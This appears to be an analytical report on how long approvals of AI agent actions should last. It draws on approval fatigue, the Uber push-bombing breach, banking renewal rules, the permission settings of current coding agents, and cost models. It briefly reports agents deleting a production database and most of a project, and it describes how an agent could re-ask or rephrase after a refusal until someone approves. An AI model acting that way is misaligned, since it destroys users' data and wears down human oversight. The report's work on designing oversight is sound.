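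Approval requests consist mostly of text, and the closest experiment used email. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 messages each in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. The sample was only 33 people, all students, according to the security company Kaspersky. At the lowest rate each person saw only three attacks, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

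Wolfe reports that most laboratory attempts to cure the effect failed. One thing that did seem to help was a burst of practice in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. The equivalent for approvals would be occasional practice sessions with planted bad requests and immediate feedback.

### How unchanged re-approvals make problems rarer

Asking for re-approval can contribute to both effects. It repeats a request the person has already seen and, if nothing has changed, lowers the share of requests that should be refused.

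Suppose an engineer gets 200 requests a month and should refuse four of them, or 2%. The company then shortens the validity window, which adds 200 re-approvals a month. If the original approvals are all still sound, she should now refuse four requests out of 400, or 1%. With 600 re-approvals instead of 200, she has to find the same four among 800 requests, or 0.5%.

If drift has made the actions in two of the 200 re-approvals unacceptable, she should refuse six requests out of 400, or 1.5%. That is still less than the original 2%, although the new requests include two problems she would otherwise never have seen. If drift has affected ten of them, the share rises to 14 out of 400, or 3.5%. Re-approvals make problems rarer whenever a smaller share of them should be refused than of the other requests. A short window therefore harms attention most where drift is uncommon, which is also where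 it offers the least protection.

Automated checks can raise or lower the share. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which software that stops most attacks makes people more likely to miss the rest. A classifier that blocked 89% of the bad requests before the engineer saw them would have this effect. On average, fewer than one of her original four bad requests would reach her each month, among 196 harmless ones.

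Revalidation raises the share of requests that should be refused if it filters out the harmless repeats. If drift has affected two of the 200 re-approvals, a check that correctly clears the other 198 leaves the engineer with 202 requests, six of which she should refuse. That is about 3%, or twice the share she would face if every lapsed approval came back to her.

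## What have repeated login and bank prompts shown?

Companies asked people to confirm logins long before anyone asked them to approve an AI agent's actions. Attackers have learned to exploit those login requests, and several rule-makers have since decided that people should be asked less often. Both developments are relevant to how long an approval should last, although confirming a login is different from approving an agent's action.

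### The Uber breach

In September 2022 an attacker got into the internal systems of the ride-hailing company Uber after a contractor accepted a login request that the contractor had not started. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), malware on the contractor's personal device had exposed their Uber password, which the attacker probably bought on the dark web. Uber also used two-factor authentication, which requires a second confirmation of identity, so the contractor had to approve each login. The attacker tried to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sent the contractor a new request. These requests kept the attacker out until the contractor accepted one.

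From there the attacker reached several other employees' accounts and gained wider permissions in tools such as Slack, the company's messaging service. They posted a message to the whole company and downloaded some internal messages, as well as information from a tool for managing invoices. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached customer accounts or the systems that run its apps.

Dark Reading's *Uber*, a news article published a few days after the breach, reports that the attacker contacted the contractor on WhatsApp after the early refusals, posed as technical support and told them to accept the request. Uber's account doesn't include this detail. If it is true, the contractor may have accepted because a supposed colleague told them to, and fatigue may have played a smaller part than is usually suggested.

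This was push-bombing, also called MFA (multi-factor authentication) fatigue. According to *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, an attacker with a stolen password can generate hundreds of login requests in a short time. The account owner may then accept one by accident, to make the requests stop, or because they assume one is legitimate.

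*Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that, in Microsoft's studies, about 1% of users accept the first login request when they can approve it with a tap or their usual PIN. An attacker with the passwords of 1,000 employees could therefore expect to get into about ten accounts by sending each employee a single request, without relying on fatigue.

The 1% figure doesn't measure how many people give in after ten or fifty requests. If every request had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 requests would succeed about 63% of the time. But people who refuse the first request are probably more careful than those who accept it, and some will report the attack, while others will wear down. We can't tell from the 1% figure which effect is larger.

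It is also far below the 86% of testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's trial. The gap is probably due more to differences in the requests than in the people. A login request that arrives when nobody is logging in is suspicious in itself, and refusing it doesn't interrupt anything the user is doing. Anthropic's testers were working with an agent that had been sending them legitimate requests all session, and a refusal would have delayed the work. Bad requests from agents will usually arrive under similar conditions.

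### Did short windows cause the breach?

The requests at Uber came from the attacker's login attempts, not from an expired approval. Longer sessions would not have prevented them, because a login session normally belongs to the device where the person signed in, and an attacker on another device has to start a new one. The breach shows that repeated requests can wear someone down until they approve, when approval takes only a simple yes. It isn't evidence that frequent scheduled re-approval leads to breaches.

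In one respect push-bombing and re-approval are opposites. An attacker needs one yes out of many requests, so each extra request is another chance to get in. Re-approval needs a yes every time, so each extra request is another chance to stop a bad action. Suppose an engineer has a 10% chance of noticing what is wrong with a deletion each time she sees it. If the system asks her once, she misses the problem 90% of the time. If it asks three times before the deletion runs, and she looks afresh each time, she misses it 73% of the time. (Habituation makes that optimistic, since her third look will probably be worse than her first.)

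The Uber pattern appears in agent software if the agent can ask again after a refusal. It may rephrase the request or split the work into smaller steps, even without malicious intent. If the engineer refuses a bad request 90% of the time and the agent can ask ten times, it has about a 65% chance of getting at least one approval.

CISA recommends that organisations investigate refused login requests, because a refusal may mean that somebody has stolen the password. Weinert describes software that raises a user's risk rating when a suspicious login fails at the approval step. The software can then make the user change their password, which stops the requests. An approval system for agents could likewise block a refused action until a person has investigated why the agent keeps requesting it.

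Short windows are still linked to push-bombing, because routine requests make an unexpected one look normal. Someone who sees ten login requests a day may assume that a request at midnight means some program has logged them out again, while someone who sees one a month has good reason to wonder about it. Microsoft warns in its documentation for the Entra login service that people who enter their credentials out of habit may also enter them into malicious prompts. This warning is plausible but isn't a measurement, and Uber's account doesn't include how many genuine requests the contractor was used to getting.

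The same thing could happen with agents. If the engineer spends her day renewing lapsed approvals, an attacker could disguise a harmful request as another renewal of last week's customer deletion. The short window would make the harmful request harder to notice, though it would not cause the attack.

### Number matching

The main defense against push-bombing is number matching, in which the login screen shows a number (two digits in Microsoft's version) that the person must type into the app on their phone to approve the login. If an attacker started the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the person with the phone doesn't know what number to type.

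Number matching ties approval to a login that the person started. Even an exhausted contractor who wants to accept a request just to stop the prompts can't do so without the number. CISA adds that sending more requests no longer helps the attacker much, since each request has its own number.

An attacker can still get around number matching by sending the number to the user. If Dark Reading's report is right, Uber's attacker was already in touch with the contractor on WhatsApp and could have sent the number along with the instruction to accept, though this request would have been stranger and perhaps more suspicious. Weinert reports that number matching eliminated these attacks in live customer environments when the prompt also showed where the login came from and which app it was for. CISA is more cautious, calling number matching one of the best interim measures but ranking it below phishing-resistant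 login, which is designed to withstand attackers who trick people into helping them.

For an agent's approvals, number matching would show that a request came from the session the engineer started. That would help against forged requests, but not against real requests that are unwise. In the customer records example, the engineer started the agent and the agent's request is in good faith, so the number on her screen matches even though one of the 400 customers is still suing the company. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial also appeared in the testers' own sessions, so all 1,053 testers would have had a matching number.

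A closer equivalent would make the person type a detail from the request. If Monday's deletion required the engineer to type the number of records, she would enter 430 and might remember that she had approved 400. But people can copy a number without asking why it has changed.

### Longer login sessions

Some of the organisations that set login rules have moved towards asking users to log in less often. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's guidelines on digital identity, sets limits on how long a session can last overall and how long it can be inactive. For the middle of its three assurance levels, NIST used to require a new login after 12 hours, or after 30 minutes of inactivity. The 2025 edition of NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* recommends at most 24 hours overall and one hour of inactivity.

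The limits depend heavily on the stakes. At the lowest level, NIST recommends at most 30 days and doesn't require an inactivity timer. At the highest level, it sets a firm maximum of 12 hours and recommends an inactivity limit of 15 minutes.

NIST's *Session Management* advises against making people present their credentials constantly, because they look for workarounds, such as letting software store the PIN or other secret that unlocks their login device. A new login then no longer shows that the person meant to log in or was there recently. This is a reason to have sessions, but it doesn't show that a 24-hour session is better than a 12-hour one.

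Microsoft goes much further in Entra, where the default is a rolling window of 90 days. It acknowledges that this may sound alarming but says other events end the session early. Users have to sign in again if they change their password, an administrator disables their account, or their device stops complying with company policy. By default, Entra doesn't ask them to sign in again as long as the security of their session hasn't changed.

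Microsoft also lets companies require a fresh login every time for particular actions, such as taking on an administrator's privileges, though the system still allows five minutes between prompts. It advises companies to limit how many applications use this setting, because too many prompts can cause fatigue and make phishing easier. Microsoft chose the 90-day default for ordinary access, with automatic checks in the background and stricter rules available for dangerous cases, so the default does not show that 90 days is safe in general.

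### The European bank rule

The best-documented argument over a renewal interval comes from European banking. EU law requires people to prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone, when they access their payment accounts online. This requirement, called strong customer authentication, also applies when they use an account information service, such as a budgeting app or bookkeeping software that reads their bank accounts. To make such services workable, the European Banking Authority (EBA) created an exemption that let a bank skip the authentication if the customer had completed it within the last 90 days and the service saw only the balance and recent transactions.

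Banks could choose whether to use the exemption. Some asked customers to authenticate every 90 days, some more often, and some at every access. The EBA's consultation (2021) proposed making the exemption mandatory for access through these services and doubling the interval to 180 days. After receiving 1,278 responses, the EBA kept both proposals in its *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022). The change applied from 25 July 2023, according to FIN's *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023* (2022).

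The EBA gave several reasons:

- A customer with accounts at several banks had to renew with each of them, often on different dates.
- Bookkeeping and budgeting software often has to read an account while the customer is away, which is impossible if the bank wants the customer to authenticate each time.
- Customers were abandoning the services, which worked against the law's aim of encouraging competition and innovation.

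The EBA also argued that the risk was limited because the services are regulated, see only restricted data, and must identify themselves to the bank with a certificate whenever they connect. A bank can demand authentication before the 180 days are up if it has documented reasons to suspect fraud. In its cost-benefit table, the EBA called the increase in fraud risk "insignificant" but did not quantify it.

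#### How many customers did renewal lose?

The figures on lost customers come from an interested party, FDATA, a trade group for companies that access bank accounts on customers' behalf. Using data collected from its members in 2020, FDATA reported in its *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper* that firms lost between 13% and 65% of their customers under the 90-day rule, depending on the business, and typically 20% to 40% at the 90-day mark.

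At one firm, 32.7% of users failed to renew at day 90 and stopped using the service, but more than half of them logged in again later. Of the remaining two-thirds, only 40% renewed at day 90 and the others reconnected afterwards, so only about 27% of all users renewed on time. Many of the rest evidently still wanted the service, and some had to set it up again from scratch.

FDATA also cited a cloud accounting company's survey of nearly 500 bookkeepers and accountants. About 77% said they often had to work with out-of-date records because a client had not renewed. Some clients suggested adding the accountant as a user of their bank account so that the accountant could do the renewals. A rule meant to confirm the account holder's presence had led some clients to suggest that somebody else stand in for them, much as a user might select "always allow" to stop an agent asking. This is probably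 the most useful finding here for anyone who designs approvals.

The banks had an interest too, since some of these services compete with them. In its *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper*, the European Banking Federation questioned whether renewal was driving customers away. Perhaps they no longer wanted the service. For any who didn't, expiry usefully ended a grant they no longer needed. FDATA's own example suggests that both sides were partly right, since more than half of the users who dropped out came back and the rest did not.

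The federation had other objections:

- A fraudster with access to the data could keep collecting it for 180 days, and use what they learned to impersonate the bank in a later scam.
- If a service made a mistake in handling a customer's withdrawal of consent, it would keep reading the account until the interval ran out.
- Some services need the data only once, for example to decide on a loan, and have no reason to keep access for half a year.

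The EBA's stakeholder advisory group also complained that the EBA had no concrete evidence for the change, and that two years of experience was too little. Some other respondents wanted a year or more, or no renewal at all. The EBA replied that abolishing renewal would require a change in the law, and that 180 days struck a good balance between security and competition. That judgement is reasonable, but the figures on lost customers give no reason to choose 180 days in particular. FDATA wanted 365 days and expected a similar loss of customers at day 180 as at day 90. If each renewal loses a fixed share of customers, doubling the interval halves how often customers are lost but doesn't reduce the share lost each time.

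#### Where the rule stands in 2026

The 180-day rule still applies, but the EU is replacing the law behind it. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council of member states' governments adopted the new payment rules on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. At the start of November, the rules still needed a second reading in the European Parliament, signature and official publication. The new regulation will apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication, according to the news agency report *Ue* (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor). In April, the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) expected the rules to apply in the first half of 2028, assuming publication by early summer 2026. If they are published in early 2027, they would apply in the second half of 2028.

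The new rules keep the 180 days. The law firm A&L Goodbody explains that the bank will authenticate the customer only at the first access, and the account information service will handle renewals. This addresses FDATA's complaint that banks controlled a step at which their competitors lost customers. But a service that loses a customer whenever a renewal fails has an incentive to make renewal easy, perhaps easier than it should be. A company that sells an agent and also designs the agent's approval screen has the same incentive to make approval easy.

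### Proving who is present and approving an action

All these intervals concern authentication, which establishes who somebody is. NIST says a repeated login is meant to confirm that the person is still there and hasn't, for example, walked away without logging out. An approval also has to establish that a person considered an action and found it acceptable.

| Request | What a yes should establish | Is a habitual yes good enough? |
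|---|---|---|
| Log in again | The right person is present | Usually, if that person started the login |
| Renew a service's access to bank data | The account holder is present and still wants the service | Only for the first part |
| Approve an agent's action | A person has judged the action acceptable | No |

Needless repetition does more damage to approvals than to logins. A bored employee who puts a finger on a sensor for the tenth time that day still proves who she is, and her attention hardly matters as long as the request is genuine. But when a bored engineer approves a deletion for the tenth time, her approval doesn't show that she considered it. NIST and Microsoft worry about excessive prompts even for logins, where a habitual yes mostly works, so designers of approval systems should worry more.

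Login time limits don't carry over to approvals, because the two go stale for different reasons. A login goes stale mainly when somebody else takes over the session. An approval can go stale even while the right person is at the right computer, because a price has risen or a vendor has been added to a blocklist. We can't infer from a 24-hour session limit how quickly invoices change. The argument against pointless requests does apply to agents.

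The European rules treat reading account data differently from moving money. The 180 days cover looking at a balance and recent transactions. The EBA stressed that starting an electronic payment still requires its own authentication, though the rules exempt some cases. Under the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a bank may accept the code that an authentication produces only once. The 180-day rule is therefore a poor argument for letting an agent act for six months on one approval.

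Login timers also do little to control work that continues after the person leaves. Microsoft gives the example of a company that requires a new login every hour. A user signs in at midnight, starts uploading a document through the browser, and locks the computer ten minutes later. The upload finishes while the user is away, and the user has to sign in again only on returning at 02:45. This is convenient for a document upload, but the one-hour limit would not have stopped an agent from deleting customer records in the background.

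NIST warns that a service must not treat a valid access token as a sign that the person is present, because the token can stay valid long after they have left. Likewise, an agent working through the night still has valid credentials even though nobody is there to notice a failed backup.

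## How long do approvals last in current AI agents?

In most current AI agents, an approval lasts for a single action, until the session ends, or until somebody removes it. Approvals rarely expire after a set number of hours or days, as logins and bank access do under NIST and EBA rules. A user who wants to approve an action for a week therefore usually has to give an approval with no expiry date.

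### What a yes covers in four products

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, the command-line version of GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT all let the user approve a single action or give an approval that lasts longer. The first three are coding agents. ChatGPT is a general assistant that can also act through connected apps, such as a user's email account.

| Agent | Shortest approval | Session or conversation | Saved for later sessions | What ends the saved grant |
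|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | one action | file edits | shell commands and web domains, within one code repository | the user deletes the rule in the permissions menu |
| Codex | one action | that type of action; for websites, one turn or one thread | shell commands in any project; websites and desktop apps | the user edits the rules file, or removes the app in settings |
| GitHub Copilot | one action | the tool | tools, within one repository or folder; web domains everywhere | a reset command (tools in the current location), or editing the settings |
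| ChatGPT with connected apps | one action | none listed | low-risk actions, or all supported actions, on one connected account | the user changes the setting or disconnects the account |

In Claude Code, approvals can last longer for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) than for file edits, even though shell commands are more powerful. An approval for file edits ends with the session. If the user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to every future session in the same repository, which Anthropic's *Configure permissions* calls permanent. The rule covers only the command it names.

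A longer approval can cover more than the command on the screen. In Anthropic's example, the agent asks to run a project's tests with the command "npm test", and the longer approval covers any command that begins with "npm test". Claude Code offers a longer approval only when the request can show everything it would allow. Otherwise the user can approve the action once or write a rule by hand.

Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI (2026). They can also add a command to a list of allowed commands. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex stores this list with the user's own settings, so it applies beyond the project where the user first approved the command. For desktop programs, OpenAI offers an "Always allow" option that lasts until the user removes the program from a list.

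According to GitHub, Copilot's first approval option allows a command "this time only", and the second approves the tool for the rest of the session. Some requests also offer to save the approval for the current repository. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* adds that a permanent approval of a web address covers the whole domain in all of the user's sessions.

ChatGPT's longest approval, "Always allow", is unavailable to members of company-managed workspaces and for any action that needs an extra safety review, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Changing the permission later does not disconnect the app, which is a separate step.

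The products also differ in how quickly a user can withdraw an approval. In Claude Code, deleting a rule takes effect at the agent's next tool call, even in the middle of a task. Codex reads its rules files when it starts, so a deleted rule probably stays in force until the user restarts the program. Copilot's reset command cancels the approvals from the current session and the saved tool approvals for the current location, but the user has to remove saved approvals for other locations by hand. In Claude Code and Copilot, a rule that forbids an action overrides a saved approval, so a company can block the action without finding and deleting the approval.

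Finishing the work does not end any of these saved grants. If an engineer allows a data-migration command in March for a job that takes two days, the rule still allows it in December unless she remembers to remove the rule. She has little reason to remember, because the rule's only effect is to stop the approval requests.

### Sessions, turns and threads

A session grant lasts until the session ends. Anthropic now promotes leaving Claude Code running for hours on large tasks. If the engineer in the customer records example approves a deletion tool for the session on Friday and leaves the session open, her approval still covers Monday's run, but if she closes the program after ten minutes, the approval ends then.

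Codex lets administrators set how long approvals last for each website. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes an "approval duration" of either one turn or one thread. A turn is the agent's work in response to one user message, and a thread is the whole conversation. Administrators can also stop employees from saving permanent approvals.

An approval tied to a turn expires when the user sends a new message, which may change the task. A timer misses this kind of drift. But a turn can run for hours, and the approval stays valid throughout, even if prices and files change. It can also expire too early, for example when the user's next message only asks the agent to continue.

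### Frameworks for building agents

A developer who builds an agent has to decide what happens while a request waits. Cloudflare describes three mechanisms with very different waits:

- A tool provider's question to the user typically gets an answer within minutes.
- A workflow approval, which pauses a whole task, can wait for months or years.
- A Code Mode approval, which pauses a program the agent has written just before it calls an outside service, waits until an expiry time that the developer sets.

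These are all pending periods, and none of them limits how long an approval stays valid. Cloudflare's sample code also sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24 hours, which makes an answer more likely but doesn't update the facts behind the request.

After a person approves an action in Code Mode, the system runs the agent's program again from the start. Until it reaches the approved call, it reuses the recorded results of calls that already succeeded instead of repeating them. If the program looked up a price on Monday and the person approves the purchase on Thursday, the program continues with Monday's price. As with the expense claim in Cloudflare's other sample, a short validity window would not catch this.

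Another of Cloudflare's samples requires several people to approve the same action. It records when each person approved but never checks how old those approvals are. If two managers must approve a payment, and one approves on Monday and the other on Friday, the payment goes out on Friday even though the first approval is four days old. A developer could fix this by giving each approval an expiry time, or by asking the first manager again if the second takes too long. Asking again adds a request, and if both managers are slow, each one's approval could repeatedly become too old before the other responds.

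Of the products here, Codex comes closest to limiting both periods, but each limit applies to a different kind of request. Approvals for websites can lapse at the end of a turn. Requests for user input, which Codex can use to ask about actions in connected apps, also disappear if the turn ends or the user interrupts it, according to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*. Neither limit depends on elapsed time. The fifteen-minute windows described earlier come from lecture code and a draft specification, not from a widely used agent.

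One-time approvals in a coding agent have no time limit, but this does little harm. The command normally runs as soon as the user approves it, so there is hardly any time for circumstances to change. An expiry date would make a difference for saved grants, but they don't have one.

### Expiry in agent payments

Payment schemes do set time limits. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 to let people buy from shops through an assistant such as ChatGPT. In its first version, the buyer's approval leads to a payment credential limited to one merchant and one checkout, with a set currency, maximum amount and expiry time.

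The two main limits, a spending cap and an expiry time, protect against different problems. Suppose a buyer approves a $500 ticket, and the credential is capped at $500 and expires after 30 minutes. If the price rises to $700 after two minutes, the cap stops the purchase. If the shop doesn't try to charge the buyer until the next day, when the buyer may already have bought a ticket elsewhere, the expiry time stops the purchase even though the price is the same.

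Neither limit would block the purchase if the buyer changed their mind after five minutes, or if the airline moved the flight to an inconvenient hour at the same price. The cap works because the most important fact about a purchase is often a single number. A comparable cap is harder to write for an approval to delete customer records, although a maximum of 400 would at least have stopped Monday's run from deleting 430.

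### What users choose

Many Claude Code users choose the long-lived options. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking for approval, and 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

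The rules are often very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can then run any Python program it writes. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; otherwise, about half did. The share of users with rules was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

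These figures are better evidence of users' habits than of danger. The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once, for a harmless command. Some of the sessions without checks may have run in an isolated environment where the agent could do little damage, the only setting where Anthropic recommends running without checks. The figures also predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. In auto mode, software reviews the agent's actions.

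Not everyone wants to grant permanent approval. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which people could set standing rules for an agent in advance and chose "ask" for most of them. Some practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave blanket approval but kept credentials or certain commands off limits. People who want to be consulted may well still click "don't ask again" when they are busy.

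Long-lived approvals tend to accumulate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. The paper argues that each "always allow" click or session-wide approval widens what the agent may do, and that no product has a principled way to narrow it again. As an example of the harm, it cites an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database in July 2025, and it attributes the deletion to settings that gave the agent write access to live data during a development task. The incident shows that overly broad access is dangerous, but not that the agent's access had grown over time.

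### Automatic approval in reports of damaged files

Some of the harm from agents occurs when nobody is reviewing their actions. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. (YOLO, short for "you only live once", is a nickname for running an agent without approval requests.) Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing damage.

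The researchers judged that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and requests that didn't tell the user enough played a part in 31; some cases involved both. In one case with an uninformative request, approving a routine-looking command to run a setup script also authorised whatever code the script contained. A shorter validity window would not have helped, because a new approval would have relied on the same request.

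One report describes a permission that may have outlasted its purpose. A user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its protection against deletions so that it could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Ending the permission when the clean-up finished might have prevented the loss, unless the deletion was part of the clean-up.

The 80 reports are about 28% of the 290. If a quarter of all sessions run without checks, as Anthropic found for Claude Code, we would expect about a quarter of the accidents to happen in those sessions even if the checks made no difference. This comparison is rough, since the reports cover 13 products and an earlier period, and include flaws as well as accidents. But it shows that we can't determine from the count alone whether automatic approval causes accidents or how much more dangerous it is. We would also need to know how much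 work agents did with and without checks.

Public reports are also a skewed sample, because people are more likely to write about an agent that wiped a drive than about one that damaged a file they could quickly restore. The researchers blamed the model in 168 of the 290 reports and the surrounding software in 218, so at least 96 involved both.

### How a short window can lead to a permanent grant

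Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative requests lead users to choose "always allow". If they are right, a company that shortens its validity windows could end up with older approvals than before, because more frequent requests could push users to "always allow".

Suppose ten engineers use an agent that needs the same permission throughout the day. Each approves it every morning for an eight-hour session, so the approval is four hours old on average when the agent relies on it. The company then cuts the window to one hour. Nine engineers renew their approval every hour, which lowers its average age to half an hour. The tenth gets tired of the requests and saves a permanent rule. Over a year of 2,000 working hours, that approval is on average 1,000 working hours old. The average across all ten engineers rises from four working hours to about 100.

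| | Average age of the approval when the agent uses it |
|---|---|
| Ten engineers with an eight-hour window | 4 hours |
| Nine engineers with a one-hour window | 0.5 hours |
| One engineer with a permanent rule | 1,000 hours |
| All ten after the change | about 100 hours |

An approval's age is a poor measure of its danger, as the simulated systems showed, and a permanent rule for running tests may never do any harm. The example also assumes that the tenth engineer would not have saved the rule anyway. But it shows that a few people can cancel the benefit of short approvals for everyone if they can avoid them by granting permanent ones.

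Agent makers themselves sometimes suggest loosening or bypassing approvals. In the agent from the data company Snowflake, an approval covers only the exact statement the user saw, and any change to it triggers a new request. For users who find this tiresome, Snowflake's *Permission modes* suggests approving for the session, or bypassing approvals altogether in a trusted context. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice in Codex before April 2026, between frequent requests and full access with less oversight. Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll company, switched to auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely.

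This evidence is consistent with short approval windows causing permanent grants, but doesn't prove that they do. Anthropic's figures show that many people receive approval requests and many choose to end them, but not that people who received more requests were more likely to do so, or that anyone did so because an approval had expired. Some users may turn the checks off because they want the agent to work overnight. Gusto's explanation also comes from a customer story that Anthropic chose to publish.

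A maker could settle the question fairly easily by randomly assigning users to approvals that last an hour, a day or a week, then counting how many in each group later save a permanent rule or turn the checks off. It could also offer some users a one-week approval alongside the permanent one. If many chose the week, that would suggest people save permanent rules partly because the menu has no option between one session and forever.

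## Is there a best length for the window?

We could work out the best window for an approval if we knew how often drift occurs, how much harm it does, how much each request costs and how often the reviewer notices a problem. Nobody seems to have measured all four for a real agent, but two simple models show how each affects the answer. A worse reviewer makes the best window longer in the model of a single irreversible action, but shorter in the model of a standing grant. Both models are illustrations, and their dollar figures are invented.

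### One irreversible action

Suppose the engineer approves the customer deletion, and the job is ready to run *a* hours later. The system can either run it or ask her again. Drift occurs at an average rate of λ per hour, so the chance that it has occurred by then is 1 − e^(−λa). Running the job after drift loses *L* dollars. Asking her again costs *c* dollars, and she notices drift with probability *q*, her detection rate.

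Asking again prevents a loss only if drift has arrived and she notices it. It is therefore worth the cost only if

q(1 − e^(−λa))L > c

The best window ends at the age where the two sides are equal. That age is roughly c/(qλL), as long as it is short compared with the usual time between drifts. Doubling the drift rate, the loss or the detection rate halves the window.

Suppose the loss is $10,000, a request costs $2 (two minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour), and λ is 0.01 per hour, or one drift every 100 hours on average. The best window is then about one minute with a perfect reviewer, 7 minutes with a detection rate of 0.17, and 24 minutes with a rate of 0.05. The last two rates are from early and late in a session in Anthropic's trial, which used clearly dangerous commands, and drift may be harder to spot.

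| Loss if the action runs after drift | Perfect reviewer | Detection rate 0.17 | Detection rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 minute | 7 minutes | 24 minutes |
| $100 | 2 hours | 12.5 hours | 51 hours |
| $30 | 7 hours | 50 hours | never ask again |

The last entry is "never" because a reviewer who notices 5% of problems saves at most $1.50 on a $30 loss, which is less than the request costs.

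The best window is longer with a worse reviewer because asking that reviewer achieves less. The longer window isn't safer. When it ends, the expected loss from running the $10,000 job without asking is $40 with the 5% reviewer, compared with $2 with the perfect reviewer.

If the job runs after four hours, the expected loss is about $392. Asking a reviewer with a detection rate of 0.17 costs $2 and reduces the expected loss by $67, to $325. If the clean-up is worth only $100 to the company, the sensible choice is to cancel it or find a better check.

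The $2 may also be far too low, because it covers only the engineer's time. Suppose each extra request lowers her detection rate by a tenth of a percentage point for the rest of the month, and four bad requests worth $10,000 each are still to come. Each extra request then costs another $40 in expected losses from missed problems. At a detection rate of 0.17, the best window grows from 7 minutes to two and a half hours.

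The constant drift rate is a simplification too, since the share of changed verdicts barely rose with age in most of the simulated systems that Shraga and colleagues studied. If the risk jumps immediately after approval and then stays level, an approval's age does not help predict the risk. The system should then request a new approval either before every delayed run or never, depending on whether that risk is high enough to justify the request.

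*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar comparison to decide what share of an agent's actions a person should review. If errors don't spread from one action to the next, the best policy is to review every action when the expected harm of an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of a review, and to review none otherwise. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. In one example, where the harm per action is about a third of the review cost, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. The formula again assumes a perfect reviewer, since it counts every reviewed action as harmless.

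### A standing grant

Suppose the agent has a standing grant to delete inactive records as it finds them, and the engineer renews the grant every *T* hours. Once conditions drift, for example because of a new rule on how long the company keeps data, the agent does *h* dollars of harm per hour until she notices at a renewal and stops it.

The cost per hour has two parts. Renewals cost c/T. The harm depends on how long drift goes unnoticed:

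- Drift arrives on average halfway between two renewals, so T/2 hours pass before the engineer next looks.
- If she notices with probability *q* each time, she needs 1/q looks on average. After the first look, that means another 1/q − 1 intervals of *T* hours.
- Together, drift lasts T/2 + T(1/q − 1) hours, which simplifies to T(1/q − 1/2).

With λ drifts per hour, the total cost per hour is

c/T + hλT(1/q − 1/2)

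This is accurate as long as the agent spends only a small part of its time working after drift. The cost is lowest where the two parts are equal, which gives

T = √(c / (hλ(1/q − 1/2)))

With a request cost of $1, harm of $50 an hour and λ of 0.01, the best interval for a perfect reviewer is two hours, at a total cost of $1 an hour. At a constant detection rate of 0.17, the best interval falls to about 37 minutes and the cost rises to $3.28 an hour. At a rate of 0.05, the best interval is 19 minutes and the cost is $6.24 an hour. The best interval is shorter for a worse reviewer here because each renewal is another chance to notice a problem.

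Engineers developed this mathematics before AI agents existed, to study machines whose failures only an inspection can reveal. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* balances the cost of checks against the loss from an undetected failure in the same way. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) adds inspections that sometimes miss a failure, and its formula contains the same factor, 1/q − 1/2, in different notation.

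Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, find a similar square-root rule for how often a company should re-evaluate a deployed agent. They studied an agent that conducts job interviews by video, using 2,611 human-scored recordings. They estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty about the agent's reliability is as large as the biggest change they saw from a software release. The estimate is imprecise and depends on a few sudden shifts. It also covers only changes in how well the agent works, not how fast invoices or customer records change.

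Because of the square root, misjudging the drift rate does limited damage. If drift is four times as frequent as the company thought, the best interval is half as long. Renewing twice or half as often as the best rate raises the total cost by only 25%, so the choice between one hour and 90 minutes probably matters little. In a numerical example, Kaio and Osaki compared the optimal inspection schedule with three simpler approximations. The time of the first inspection ranged from 114 to 131 hours, but the costs differed by less than half a percent.

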